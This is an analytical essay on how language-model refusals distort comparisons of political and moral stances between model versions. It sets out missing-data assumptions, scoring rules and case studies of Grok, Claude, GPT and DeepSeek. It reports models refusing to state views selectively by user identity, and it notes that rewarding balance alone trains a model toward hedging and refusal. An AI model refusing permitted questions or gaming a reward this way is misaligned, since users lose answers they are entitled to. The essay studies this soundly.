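The same difficulty affects studies of censorship. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply more reticent about everything. Models refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but their country of origin mattered far more.

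This is evidence that refusals depend on the topic and are associated with the developer's country. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The study also wasn't designed to measure stance, and many of its questions were factual ones about people and events.

Still, the regulations suggest one way that refusals could become MNAR. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content such as incitement to separatism. If a filter read each drafted reply on Taiwan and blocked those that favoured independence, replies that took the official line would still get through. The refused stances would then differ systematically from the answered ones on the same question. Refusal rates by topic would do little to distinguish this filter from one that blocked the whole subject.

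Small changes to a prompt can alter the refusal rate even when the request is otherwise the same. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 templates for harmful requests, such as writing a piece that disparages some group, and filled each with 41 groups. They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among nationalities, Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French consistently had some of the lowest. Among religions, all the models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. The one exception to the general pattern of differences between groups was GPT-4o, whose refusal rate did not differ significantly by gender.

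Because the prompts in each set differ only in the group, the group must cause any difference in refusals beyond chance. Such a difference would mean that refusal depends on the prompt's content, much like the gap Kashif and colleagues found between North Koreans and Americans. It wouldn't show that refusal depends on stance, since a request for stereotypes doesn't ask for the model's view. It would still matter for a survey of values if many items concerned social groups and a new release refused more items about one group than another.

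Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, found something similar with real opinion questions. They gave ten models the materials from four experiments on how Americans form political opinions, with at least 44 draws per condition. Only three models gave enough ratings to analyse all four experiments. In the first, respondents in every condition were asked about the same energy law, but some were told that they would have to justify their party preference, and others their opinion. This instruction affected how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave no rating.

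The policy was the same throughout, so topic can't account for that difference. But some of the gaps may not be refusals. In preliminary tests the reasoning models often failed to respond within 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so Pate and colleagues raised the limit to 2,000, and a few responses may still have exceeded it. Either way, the dependence they found is on the information in the prompt, which is recorded, and not on the stance.

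The best evidence that refusals depend on the user comes from Timoneda's randomised identities. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users (35%), and in 5% or fewer of its answers to any other group. By contrast, the refusal rates of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral rose by 3 to 6 percentage points with each step towards the conservative end of the five-level scale. Grok refused all groups about equally often. The pattern also varied by topic. Claude refused 96% of the time on Catalan independence, whatever the user's identity, and hardly ever on pineapple pizza.

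Claude gave 48 of its 65 scored answers on abortion to strongly conservative users, so the mean score mostly describes what it tells that group. An evaluator can correct for this by analysing each group separately, but that still leaves 91 refusals to strongly conservative users. The 48 answers included both liberal and conservative positions, and the answers Claude would have given in place of the refusals may have had a similar mix or a very different one. The evaluator can't infer which from the user's identity, because it was the same in all 139 cases.

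A refusal rate can depend strongly on the user even if the refused stances are not unusual. On climate change, Gemma took a position in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of sceptics, compared with at least 96% for everyone else. But when it took a position with strong sceptics, it scored 9.47 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus, against 10 for users who strongly accepted the evidence. If the refused answers would have been similar, the refusals barely affect the mean. An equal refusal rate across users also does not prove that stances are missing at random (MAR). Grok refused liberals and conservatives equally often on abortion, but it could still have refused whenever the stance it would have expressed was strongest.

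The closest thing to evidence about stance comes from studies that vary the side a model is asked to take. In *Clash of Languages* and in the Oversight Board's flyer requests, for example, models refused one side more often than the other. Refusals can evidently depend on the direction of the request, which makes MNAR a realistic worry. But because that direction is part of the request, it is recorded. Nobody has observed whether a version also refuses according to the view it would have stated if left to choose, and the result of Molenberghs and colleagues means that refusal rates alone could never show this.

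### Refusal rates and concealed opinion

A version's refusal rate may not reliably measure how much it conceals. Political scientists have tried a similar measure with surveys in authoritarian states, where a high rate of "don't know" answers about the government might indicate fear. But a frightened critic can also claim to support the government. If mild fear leads critics to answer "don't know" and greater fear leads them to praise the government, the nonresponse rate rises and then falls as concealment increases.

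World Values Survey data are consistent with this. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 2% of respondents declined to say how much confidence they had in the government, and fewer than 3% said they lacked it. In Pakistan in 2001, nonresponse was much more common, but more than half of respondents said they had little or no confidence. The lower nonresponse rate in Uzbekistan is therefore weak evidence that respondents there were more candid.

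Training can replace a model's refusal with an approved answer, just as fear can for a person. Pan and Xu also found that about 8% of BaiChuan's responses and 22% of DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, one Chinese model described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Some of these errors surely come from ordinary ignorance, since models from outside China were completely inaccurate 6% to 10% of the time. But DeepSeek, which refused far less often than BaiChuan, also gave more answers that withheld the correct information.

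A model can also have a high refusal rate without concealing a stance, as with Gemini's objections to Huang's numeric scale. A fall in refusals between versions therefore has at least two possible explanations. If a new release answers 90% of the questions on a list and the old one answered 40%, the extra answers may be stances the old release withheld, or positions the developer trained into the new one to replace refusals.

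## How can a change in refusal policy hide or imitate a change of stance?

The mean stance on answered questions can change between model versions because the new version takes different positions on the questions it answers or because it answers different questions. We can separate these two effects with simple arithmetic, without assuming anything about the model's stances on the questions it refused.

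### Splitting a change in the answered mean

Some items get an answer from both versions. Others are dropped, meaning that only the old version answers them, or added, meaning that only the new one does. Write B₁ for the old version's mean stance on the items both answer, and B₂ for the new version's mean stance on those same items. Then

change in answered mean = (B₂ − B₁) + added share × (added mean − B₂) − dropped share × (dropped mean − B₁)

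The added share is the fraction of the new version's answers that are to added items, and the dropped share is the fraction of the old version's answers that are to dropped items. The first term, B₂ − B₁, is the change of stance on items both versions answer. The other two terms come from the change in which items get an answer. An evaluator can calculate all three because the old version answered the dropped items and the new version answered the added ones.

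Two invented cases show how misleading the mean of the answered items can be. Both use 100 items on a scale from 0 to 10, and the old version answers all of them, with a stance of 8 on half and 4 on the other half.

| | Imitation | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| New version's stances | 50 at 8, 50 at 4 (unchanged) | 50 at 9, 50 at 6 |
| What the new version refuses | 40 of the 8s | All 50 of the 9s |
| Answered mean, old to new | 6 to 4.67 | 6 to 6 |
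| Stance change on items both answer | 0 | +2 |
| Effect of dropped items | −1.33 | −2 |
| True change in the full-set mean | 0 | +1.5 |

In the imitation case, the new version answers ten items at 8 and fifty at 4, so its answered mean is (10 × 8 + 50 × 4) / 60 = 4.67. Comparing only the two versions' means would show a fall of 1.33 points, although no stance has changed. The formula correctly attributes the whole fall to the dropped items. Its first term is zero because the 60 items that both versions answer average 4.67 in each. The dropped items made up 40% of the old version's answers and averaged 8, so they contribute −0.4 × (8 − 4.67) = −1.33.

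In the masking case, the stances rise and the full-set mean goes from 6 to 7.5. But the new version refuses every item on which its stance is 9, and its remaining answers are all 6s. The answered mean therefore stays at 6, and an evaluator would report no change. In the formula, the 2-point rise on the items both versions answer is cancelled by the loss of the dropped items, which lowers the mean by 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2.

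The rise of 2 points isn't the true change either, because the refused items rose by only one point. The evaluator couldn't learn this from the record. If the new version's stances on those 50 items had fallen from 8 to 5, its answers would have been the same, but the full-set mean would have dropped to 5.5. Similarly, in the imitation case, the 40 refused stances might have moved from 8 to 2 before the new version stopped stating them, and the full-set mean would then have fallen to 3.6. The split is exact for the items that got answers, but it gives no information about the new stances on dropped items.

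In both cases the response rate falls sharply, which should at least make an evaluator suspicious. But the answered mean can also mislead when the response rate is steady. Suppose the stances never change, but the old version refuses 20 of the 4s and the new version refuses 20 of the 8s instead. Each version answers 80 items, yet the answered mean falls from 6.5 to 5.5.

The first term also needs enough shared items to be informative, and GPT-4's fall in response rate in 2023 left rather few. The term must also exceed run-to-run noise, which differs between models. When Huang resent identical prompts after two weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after gaps of three to fourteen days.

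### A flat average and a different audience

Real comparisons are rarely as neat as the invented ones, but Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases comes fairly close. In these conversations about abortion, the refusals differ between groups of users rather than between items, but the same arithmetic applies.

Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July each gave 750 responses, scored on a scale where higher numbers favour legal abortion. Grok 3 refused 650 times and Grok 4.3 refused 600 times. Among the responses that took a position, the average fell from 5.74 to 3.58. Counting each refusal as 5, the middle of the scale, makes the change look minor, from 5.10 to 4.72, because both averages then consist mostly of 5s.

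| User's identity | Grok 3: answers out of 150 | Grok 3: mean stance | Grok 4.3: answers out of 150 | Grok 4.3: mean stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 34 | 9.24 | 44 | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 44 | 5.05 | 22 | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | – | 10 | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 20 | 1.90 | 50 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 2 | 0.00 | 24 | 0.83 |

Conservatives received 22 of Grok 3's 100 answers and 74 of Grok 4.3's 150. The content of the answers also changed. Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users strongly liberal answers, while Grok 4.3 gives them answers slightly more restrictive than the middle.

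To see how much each change matters, keep Grok 3's mix of users but give each group the average answer it got from Grok 4.3. The mean would then be 4.45. So of the total fall of 2.16 points, 1.29 comes from different answers to the same kinds of user, and 0.87 comes from a different mix of users getting answers. (One could instead hold Grok 4.3's mix fixed, but that would require Grok 3's stance towards undecided users, and it never gave one.)

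The 1.29 points come entirely from strongly liberal users, while answers to moderate conservatives moved 1.7 points towards legal abortion. Grok stopped agreeing with strong liberals and began to answer many more conservatives, who were already getting conservative answers when it didn't refuse. "Grok became more conservative on abortion" is therefore a rather loose summary.

The number of times the user asks also matters. When first asked, Grok 3 took a position in only 3 of 250 conversations, against 33 for Grok 4.3, so an audit that asked once would have had only three Grok 3 answers to compare. After the user had pressed twice, the counts were 84 and 82, so an audit that looked only at the last answer would have found almost identical response rates. But 62 of Grok 3's 84 answers went to liberals, compared with 30 of Grok 4.3's 82. The drop for strong liberals, from 9.18 to 3.93, is just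 as clear at that point, so it isn't caused by the two releases answering at different stages of the conversation.

Timoneda suggests that such changes might escape notice because users see only their own conversations. A user can embarrass a developer by quoting a partisan answer or a refusal, but a user who gets a refusal can't tell that someone with different politics got an answer. Developers therefore face less pressure to control that difference.

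The comparison has several weaknesses. The Grok 3 conversations came from an archive that predates the main study, so Timoneda had not preregistered the analysis. Every user in them has a stated identity, so Grok 3's default behaviour is unknown. A single judge, GPT-5.5, labelled and scored both releases, and it may have handled one release's style of refusal worse than the other's. Some averages also rest on very few answers, such as the two Grok 3 gave to strong conservatives.

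Both releases refused strong liberals more than 70% of the time, so the fall from 9.24 to 4.41 describes only the answers those users did get. Grok 3 may have answered mainly when it would agree with the user. If so, the stances it would have expressed in the refused cases were milder, and the real change was smaller. Nobody can check this now, because Grok 3 can no longer be queried.

### When refusals disappear

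When a new release refuses less often than the old one, the evaluator has more answers from the new release but is still missing those the old one refused to give. Scarso and colleagues observed this when they asked successive models to rate their pseudo-scientific statement between October 2025 and February 2026. They also included two control statements, one well established in biology and one long refuted. Every model rated both controls correctly and none refused, so any change in ratings of the main statement is unlikely to reflect a change in how the models use the scale.

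GPT-5.1 Chat, queried through the API, refused to rate the statement in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused in none of 20. If the two releases were equally likely to refuse and the runs were independent, all nine refusals would come from GPT-5.1 Chat about one time in fifty. Meanwhile, the mean credibility rating, excluding refused runs, rose from about 17 to 24.5 out of 100.

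It seems unlikely that the rise appeared only because GPT-5.2 Chat rated the statement in runs that would previously have ended in refusal. For GPT-5.1 Chat's full mean in November to have been 24.5, its six refused runs would have had to average about 41, but its highest rating that month was 25. One of its refusals also described the statement as aligned with scientifically unsupported and harmful claims, which suggests that a forced rating would have been low. If so, the old full-set mean was below 17, and the recorded rise understates the real one.

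Still, this result comes from one statement and one variant of the model. The standard versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never refused, and their mean rating moved the other way, from 35.9 to 20.0. An evaluator who tested only the standard variant would have reported that OpenAI's model had become more sceptical of pseudo-science, and one who tested only the chat variant would have reported the reverse.

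Claude's record depends on the route of access. On the public website, Opus 4.1 refused every time and Opus 4.6 rated the statement at 15, so a researcher who used only the website would have no earlier rating for comparison. Through the API, Opus 4.1 rated the statement at 25 and Opus 4.5 rated it at 15. The API record shows growing scepticism, while the website record shows the loss of a refusal that Scarso and colleagues consider the most defensible response in their data. Both records are accurate, but an evaluator who had only one would probably give a misleading account of the change.

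A non-answer can also be mistaken for an extreme stance. On the website, Grok 4.1 Fast rated the statement at 71.7 on average in November. In February, 13 of 15 runs returned a bare 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42, for a mean of 5.5. Through the API, its rating stayed at about 75. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown. In one run the model wrote 40 and then added a 0 in the same response, and Grok's reasoning variants, which gave moderate scores on the same website, never returned a zero. If they are right, the apparent drop is mostly a measurement failure scored as strong disbelief. Without the zeros, only two ratings remain, averaging 41.

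### Refusals that change within a release

Both kinds of error can occur without a new model release. In Huang's study, nearly all the refusals concerned the two veterinary dilemmas, and whether they occurred depended on the model, the date and the settings. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 6,064 forced-choice questions about these dilemmas, however they were worded, while GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, refused none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse the two dilemmas between two rounds of data collection, although its model name had not changed.

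Sonnet 4.6 stopped refusing the two dilemmas when given a manual reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, though it typically used only about seven across the whole study. Unless it reasoned far more on these two dilemmas than on the rest, the setting itself probably affected its refusals more than any reflection did. An evaluator who changed the reasoning setting between versions could easily mistake this effect for a new refusal policy.

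Refusing just two of twenty dilemmas could produce a spurious shift larger than a real effect that an evaluator might want to study. If a version answers all 20 at one date and only 18 at the next, with its stances unchanged, the mean of its answers shifts by a tenth of the gap between the average of the two missing stances and the average of the rest. On Huang's scale, which runs from −1 to +1, a gap of one point would produce a shift of 0.1. Turning reasoning from off to maximum moved Claude Opus 5's stances by only about 0.06.

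Huang's main analysis avoids the problem by leaving out the two dilemmas. Every version answers the same fixed list, so no items are added or dropped, and only the first term of the formula remains. The main results therefore don't cover the two dilemmas on which the models' behaviour differed most.

### What developers publish about opinions

When refusals change, it is natural to check next whether the developer has changed its rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for how models should behave. An earlier revision, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), emphasised users' freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. The December 2025 version, in force while Timoneda collected the main data, covers political topics under the headings "Don't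 have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits".

Those two headings suggest that a model should discuss any topic without pushing a view. A balanced summary of the abortion debate seems to satisfy both, but an evaluator measuring stance counts it as a refusal. A developer could therefore describe a new release as more willing to engage with politics while an audit finds that it refuses more often.

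Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action. In November 2025, Anthropic had released an evaluation of political even-handedness, which uses paired prompts to have a model argue for opposing positions and scores both even-handedness and refusal rates. The evaluation tests whether a model helps both sides equally, which a model could do whether or not it ever stated a view of its own.

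Both companies profess a kind of neutrality, but their models behave very differently when asked for an opinion. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92% of the time. When GPT-5.5 had no information about the user, its first answers averaged 6.79, on the liberal side of the 4-to-6 range that Timoneda had set in advance as neutral. A reader of the published commitments could hardly have predicted either refusal rate. Neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred, which is where many of the differences appeared.

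OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The revision also changes some default behaviours and removes much of the detailed guidance on style (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar" overall.

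Similar documents can still produce different survey results, because changing one default about when to offer a view could alter the response rate across a list of moral questions. The revision also adds guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what a user wants. A model following it may answer an evaluator's test account differently depending on what the account has discussed before, so the evaluator should start each session without a history.

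### Why a policy change does not prove a cause

Suppose a GPT release from early 2027 declines more questions about abortion than its predecessor did. The timing would be weak evidence that the October revision caused the increase. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the company acknowledges that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A rule might affect behaviour months after publication, or it might describe something OpenAI had already trained into earlier models.

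Written rules also affect replies indirectly. Developers increasingly have models, rather than human raters, write training examples and rank answers. Timoneda argues that this puts the written rules at least one step away from the behaviour. A new release usually includes other changes, such as new training data, and any of these could alter refusals as a side effect.

Large shifts can happen with no published change. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the website rated Scarso and colleagues' statement anywhere from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later, its ratings all fell between 70 and 75. The API ratings didn't move, which suggests that xAI had changed something about the website rather than the underlying model. The only public trace was a post, shared by Elon Musk, that cited internal sources on an update to Grok's system prompts. If xAI had published a new policy on political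 speech that week, many observers would surely have attributed the shift to it.

A developer's stated aims also give only limited evidence of why a model changed. xAI's leadership has presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considers too "woke", and the changes between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 fit that aim. But as Timoneda notes, an outsider can't tell whether xAI intended the changes or they were a by-product of other training decisions.

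Changing one thing at a time would give better evidence. For example, if a developer ran the same model with the old and new system prompts, any difference in refusals beyond chance would be due to the prompt. Outsiders can sometimes run a rougher check by seeing whether other companies' models changed in the same weeks. If they did, one company's policy is a less likely cause, and a shared cause, such as a news event or a change in the evaluator's procedure, is more likely.

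Proving why the answers are missing wouldn't show what they would have been, but a published rule can still help an evaluator choose between assumptions. A rule that singled out certain topics would support assuming the answers are missing at random (MAR), while a rule against sounding partisan would support assuming they are missing not at random (MNAR). "Don't have an agenda" looks more like the second kind of rule.

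## What does each way of scoring a refusal assume?

An evaluator can drop refusals, score them at the middle or the end of the scale, fill in a likely answer, or report them separately. The choice can change the result considerably, and it depends partly on what a refusal is. If the model has a view and withholds it, there is a missing number to estimate, but there may be none if the model has no view or if declining is itself its position.

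### Does a refusal hide a stance?

One reason to think so is that models often take sides before refusing a direct question in the same conversation. In Timoneda's experiment, users made four statements about their own views on abortion before asking whether it should be legal. In an exploratory test, two judges scored the lean of each reply from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), with 5 for a reply that had no lean of its own. DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three quarters of the direct questions, but they had often taken a side by then. DeepSeek's replies to the last statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Even Gemma, which refused every direct question about abortion, averaged 7.03 in its replies to strong liberals' third statement.

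All six systems took sides on pineapple pizza, so they can express at least some preferences. Some evidence also suggests that researchers can read a model's stance from its internal activity. *GYROval* asks models to choose between two courses of action that reflect opposing cultural values. In its study of open-weight models, simple classifiers trained on four models' internal activity predicted their choices with 68% to 97% accuracy, compared with 52% to 90% for always guessing the more common choice. The study covered choices the models made, so the method may not work as well on questions they refuse.

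Even if a hidden stance exists, it may not be a single number. DeepSeek seems to have at least two stances on abortion, one for conservatives and one for liberals, and the answers it refused to give would probably have varied with the user too. An evaluator estimating a missing stance therefore has to specify which user and wording the estimate applies to.

A refusal may also mean that the model has no settled view. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as the government's role in housing and electric power, many people answered almost as if they had flipped a coin each time. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. When a person has no opinion, "don't know" is a more accurate answer than an option picked to be polite.

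Some models answer readily without having a settled view. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each. DeepSeek V4 refused only 1.2% of the time, but about a quarter of its answers differed from its most common answer to the same question. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.5% of the time, and only 5% of its answers differed. Many of DeepSeek's differences may have been one step on the scale, but a high response rate is weak evidence of firm opinions. If DeepSeek's next release declined the questions on which its answers had varied most, it would arguably be withholding very few firm opinions.

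If a model has no stance on an item it refuses, its mean over the full set is undefined rather than unknown. Medical statisticians call a similar problem "truncation by death". In a trial that measures quality of life after a year, patients who died have no quality of life to measure, so filling in a value for them would be meaningless. The analyst can still compare the treatments among patients who would have survived under either one. The equivalent for two model versions is the commonly answered set, the items both would answer. The analogy is imperfect because an evaluator can often force a model to answer with a stricter prompt, though that prompt may create the stance it was meant to reveal.

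The third possibility is that restraint is a value in its own right. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has trained into its models since early 2024. One concerns subjects such as abortion and gun control, and includes the line "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Anthropic reasons that a model should respect users' independence and help them form their own judgments. Many teachers similarly keep their political opinions out of the classroom on principle, and a student who asked how they vote would learn something about their values from the refusal. On this view, a release that starts sharing opinions has changed its values even if none of the opinions are new.

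If Claude's restraint were purely a matter of principle, it should apply to everyone. It nearly does on Catalan independence, but Timoneda found that on abortion Claude Opus 4.8 took positions mainly with strong conservatives, which principled restraint doesn't explain. *GYROval* objects more broadly that refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policy, which differ between jurisdictions, so treating a refusal as a value would confuse values with rules. This objection is strongest when an outside filter blocks the reply, since the model might otherwise have answered.

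No single explanation fits every refusal. DeepSeek's refusals on abortion look like withheld stances, while Claude's on Catalan independence look more like restraint. An evaluator usually can't tell from the responses alone which explanation is right, so they need to decide which quantity to measure and then choose a scoring rule that suits it.

### Choosing the quantity first

An estimand is the exact quantity that a comparison aims to estimate. In clinical trials, the estimand can become unclear when a patient stops taking the drug, switches to another one or dies before the final measurement. The 2019 international guideline ICH E9(R1) calls these intercurrent events and describes five strategies for handling them. Under the guideline, researchers should decide how the estimand will account for each kind of event before they choose a statistical method. The table adapts the five strategies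 to refusals.

| Strategy | In a trial | With refusals | Suitable scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final measurement, whatever happened before it | The lean a reader would find in every response, including refusals | Rate the text of each response, or use the midpoint as a rough substitute |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result had the event not happened | The full-set mean, including the stances the version would have stated | Drop refusals or fill in answers, if refused items resemble answered ones |
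| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome, such as counting death as treatment failure | A result in which refusing has a value of its own | Score refusals at an extreme, or as a separate category |
| While on treatment | Use measurements taken before the event | The stances the version states when it answers | Drop refusals |
| Principal stratum | Study patients who would avoid the event under either treatment | The commonly answered set | Drop every item that either version refuses |

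The match is loose, because a refusal is itself a response and doesn't interrupt a course of treatment. But the table shows why evaluators can use the same rule and still disagree about whether it is biased. For example, dropping refusals gives an exact description of the stances a version states, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of the full-set mean.

### Dropping refusals

An evaluator who drops refusals and treats the average of the remaining responses as the mean for the full set assumes that refusals are unrelated to stance. Averaging within topics weakens the assumption to missing at random (MAR), but that may not be enough, as the abortion and tax example showed.

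The alternative is to drop whole items, so that every model is compared on the same questions. Wightman and colleagues removed 8 of their 53 questions, mostly ones on controversial topics or specific institutions. They then measured how closely each model's most common answers matched those of about 50,000 survey respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their study is about which people the models resemble, but its figures can also be used to compare versions. Claude's refusal rate rose from 8.5% in Opus 4.6 to 20.8% in Opus 4.7, while GPT's fell from 12.2% in GPT-5.2 to 4.6% in GPT-5.5. Claude's match with the respondents improved by 0.041 on the full list and 0.042 on the restricted one, so the choice of list made almost no difference. GPT's match fell by 0.002 on the full list and 0.010 on the restricted one. Both changes are small, but GPT appears to have moved slightly further from European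 opinion on the restricted list.

Restricting the list means the result no longer covers the questions that the most reticent model refused, which are often the ones an evaluator cares about most. Adding another reticent model to the study can also shrink the list for every model. Restricting the list doesn't remove all refusals either, because a question can stay on it if a model answers in only some of the 20 runs. Opus 4.7 still refused 11.8% of the time on the restricted list, so its recorded stance on some questions comes only from the runs in which it answered.

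### Scoring refusals at the midpoint

Giving each refusal the middle score may seem cautious, but as an estimate of the missing stance it assumes that the model would have been exactly neutral. It has a simple effect on the average:

midpoint-scored mean = midpoint + response rate × (answered mean − midpoint)

When refusals are scored at the midpoint, a lower response rate moves the mean score closer to the middle. Suppose a model version's answers average 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and refusals are scored as 5. If its response rate falls from 90% to 40%, its mean score falls from 7.7 to 6.2, even though the answers it gives haven't changed.

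Timoneda repeated the main analysis with every refusal scored at 5. The analysis estimates how much a system's average stance score rises with each step along the user's identity scale. Higher scores mean a more liberal stance on abortion and greater acceptance of the evidence on climate change. Scoring refusals at 5 cut DeepSeek's estimate on abortion from 1.53 to 0.36 but raised Gemma's estimate on climate change from 0.20 to 0.69.

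The formula explains why the two moved in opposite directions. The table applies it to the users at each end of the identity scale and adds Grok's answers on Catalan independence, where 10 means strong support. The values in the last column are approximate.

| System and topic | User | Response rate | Answered mean | Mean with refusals at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, abortion | Strongly conservative | 16% | 0.1 | 4.2 |
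| DeepSeek, abortion | Strongly liberal | 26% | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, climate change | Strongly sceptical | 52–58% | 9.5 | 7.3–7.6 |
| Gemma, climate change | Strongly accepting | 96–100% | 10.0 | 9.8–10.0 |
| Grok, Catalan independence | Strongly unionist | 56% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Grok, Catalan independence | Strongly pro-independence | 5% | 2.1 | 4.9 |

DeepSeek's average answers to the two groups lie on opposite sides of 5, so scoring refusals at 5 pulls both averages towards 5 and shrinks the gap between them from about 8 points to less than 2. The same happens with the other systems that refused most abortion questions. Claude's figure falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and Grok's from 0.73 to 0.15. GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time, and its figure falls less, from 0.79 to 0.70.

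Gemma's answers on climate change are close to 10 for everyone, so there was hardly any gap to shrink. But Gemma refused sceptics nearly half the time, and scoring those refusals at 5 lowers the sceptics' average by about two points. This creates a gap that reflects whom Gemma answered, and someone who saw only the averages might conclude that Gemma tells sceptics to doubt the science.

Grok's figure on Catalan independence is 0.46 when refusals are excluded and 0.47 when they are scored as 5, but the two figures reflect different behaviour. The first reflects modest variation among answers that all favour the union. The second is mostly due to unionists receiving unionist answers while strong supporters of independence usually received no answer. An evaluator who ran both analyses as a robustness check would wrongly conclude that the refusals didn't matter.

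Midpoint scoring is more defensible when the estimand is the impression responses leave on users. Timoneda notes that someone who reads a both-sides answer may get a midpoint impression, and that developers evaluate such answers this way. But this is an assumption about readers, and in the pilot Timoneda hand-coded more than a third of the unscored answers slightly above 5. Rating the text of each refusal would be better than giving them all the same number.

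If refusals are scored at the midpoint, very different models can get the same average score for their values. A model that refuses everybody, one that gives everybody a balanced opinion, and one that agrees with liberals and conservatives alike could all average 5.

### Scoring refusals at an extreme

Some studies put refusals at one end of the scale because, for their purpose, a refusal is the best or worst possible result. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models and their successors with 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Annotators rated each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and refusals fell in the lowest category.

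Scoring a refusal as 1 is a sensible way to measure the harm in a model's responses, since a bare refusal to help with a crime contains none. But Ford and colleagues warn that the scores don't distinguish refusals from harmless answers, and they attribute Claude's low scores largely to its frequent refusals. Suppose one version refuses 80% of the prompts and its answers to the rest average 2. Its harm score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If the next version refuses 40% and its answers still average 2, its score is 1.6. Users receive more harmful material from the newer version, but its average answer is no more harmful. The newer GPT and Claude models in the study refused less often than their predecessors, so their scores probably include some of this effect.

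A helpfulness score puts refusals at the opposite extreme. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched prompts about subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism. They scored whether a model treats both subjects with similar tone and framing, and separately how helpful each response is. A model that hedges about everything scores well on similarity but badly on helpfulness, and a model that argues for whatever the prompt suggests does the reverse.

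Phan and colleagues also used scores of this kind as rewards to train the model Qwen3-14B. They report that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging and refusal, because saying little is an easy way to treat both sides equally. Training with rewards for both balance and helpfulness raised Qwen's balance score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. So if a developer trains a model on a score, the way that score counts refusals can affect when the next version refuses.

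Neither extreme is a reasonable guess at a missing stance. A refusal to discuss abortion is no evidence that the model would ban or allow it in all cases. Researchers sometimes assign extreme values to refusals, but only to find the range that must contain the full-set mean.

### Filling in the most common answer

A scorer can also replace a refusal on one draw with the answer that the model usually gives to the same item. *GYROval* uses this method to check its main results, which leave refusals out. The benchmark put its scenarios to 20 models, at least 30 times each. Of 148,500 responses in English, 2,658 were unusable, and only 51 of those were explicit refusals. Most of the others were blank or impossible to parse.

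The check filled in 1,518 of the unusable responses with the most common answer. That leaves 1,140, the number of responses in the 38 cases where a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs. Those cases presumably had no answer to copy, so the method can't help with items that a version always refuses, which are usually the most troublesome.

*GYROval* mainly reports how consistently the models keep the same ranking when the role, topic, language or temperature changes. It measures this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly. Unrelated rankings would average a W of about 0.5 when two are compared, as for language and temperature, and about 0.25 when four are compared, as for role. Filling in the missing answers changed W by at most 0.0051. The conclusions are the same across the benchmark's 48 combinations of analysis choices, which also vary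 how a duplicated item and scenarios with few usable answers are treated.

This is good evidence that *GYROval*'s rankings don't depend on how it handles missing responses, but much weaker evidence that the treatment of refusals rarely matters. The check changed only about 1% of the responses, few of them refusals, and rankings can stay the same even if every model's score changes. The models were also unusually predictable, because the main runs used a setting that minimises randomness. The typical model gave the same answer to a scenario about 99.5% of the time, so its most common answer was a safe guess.

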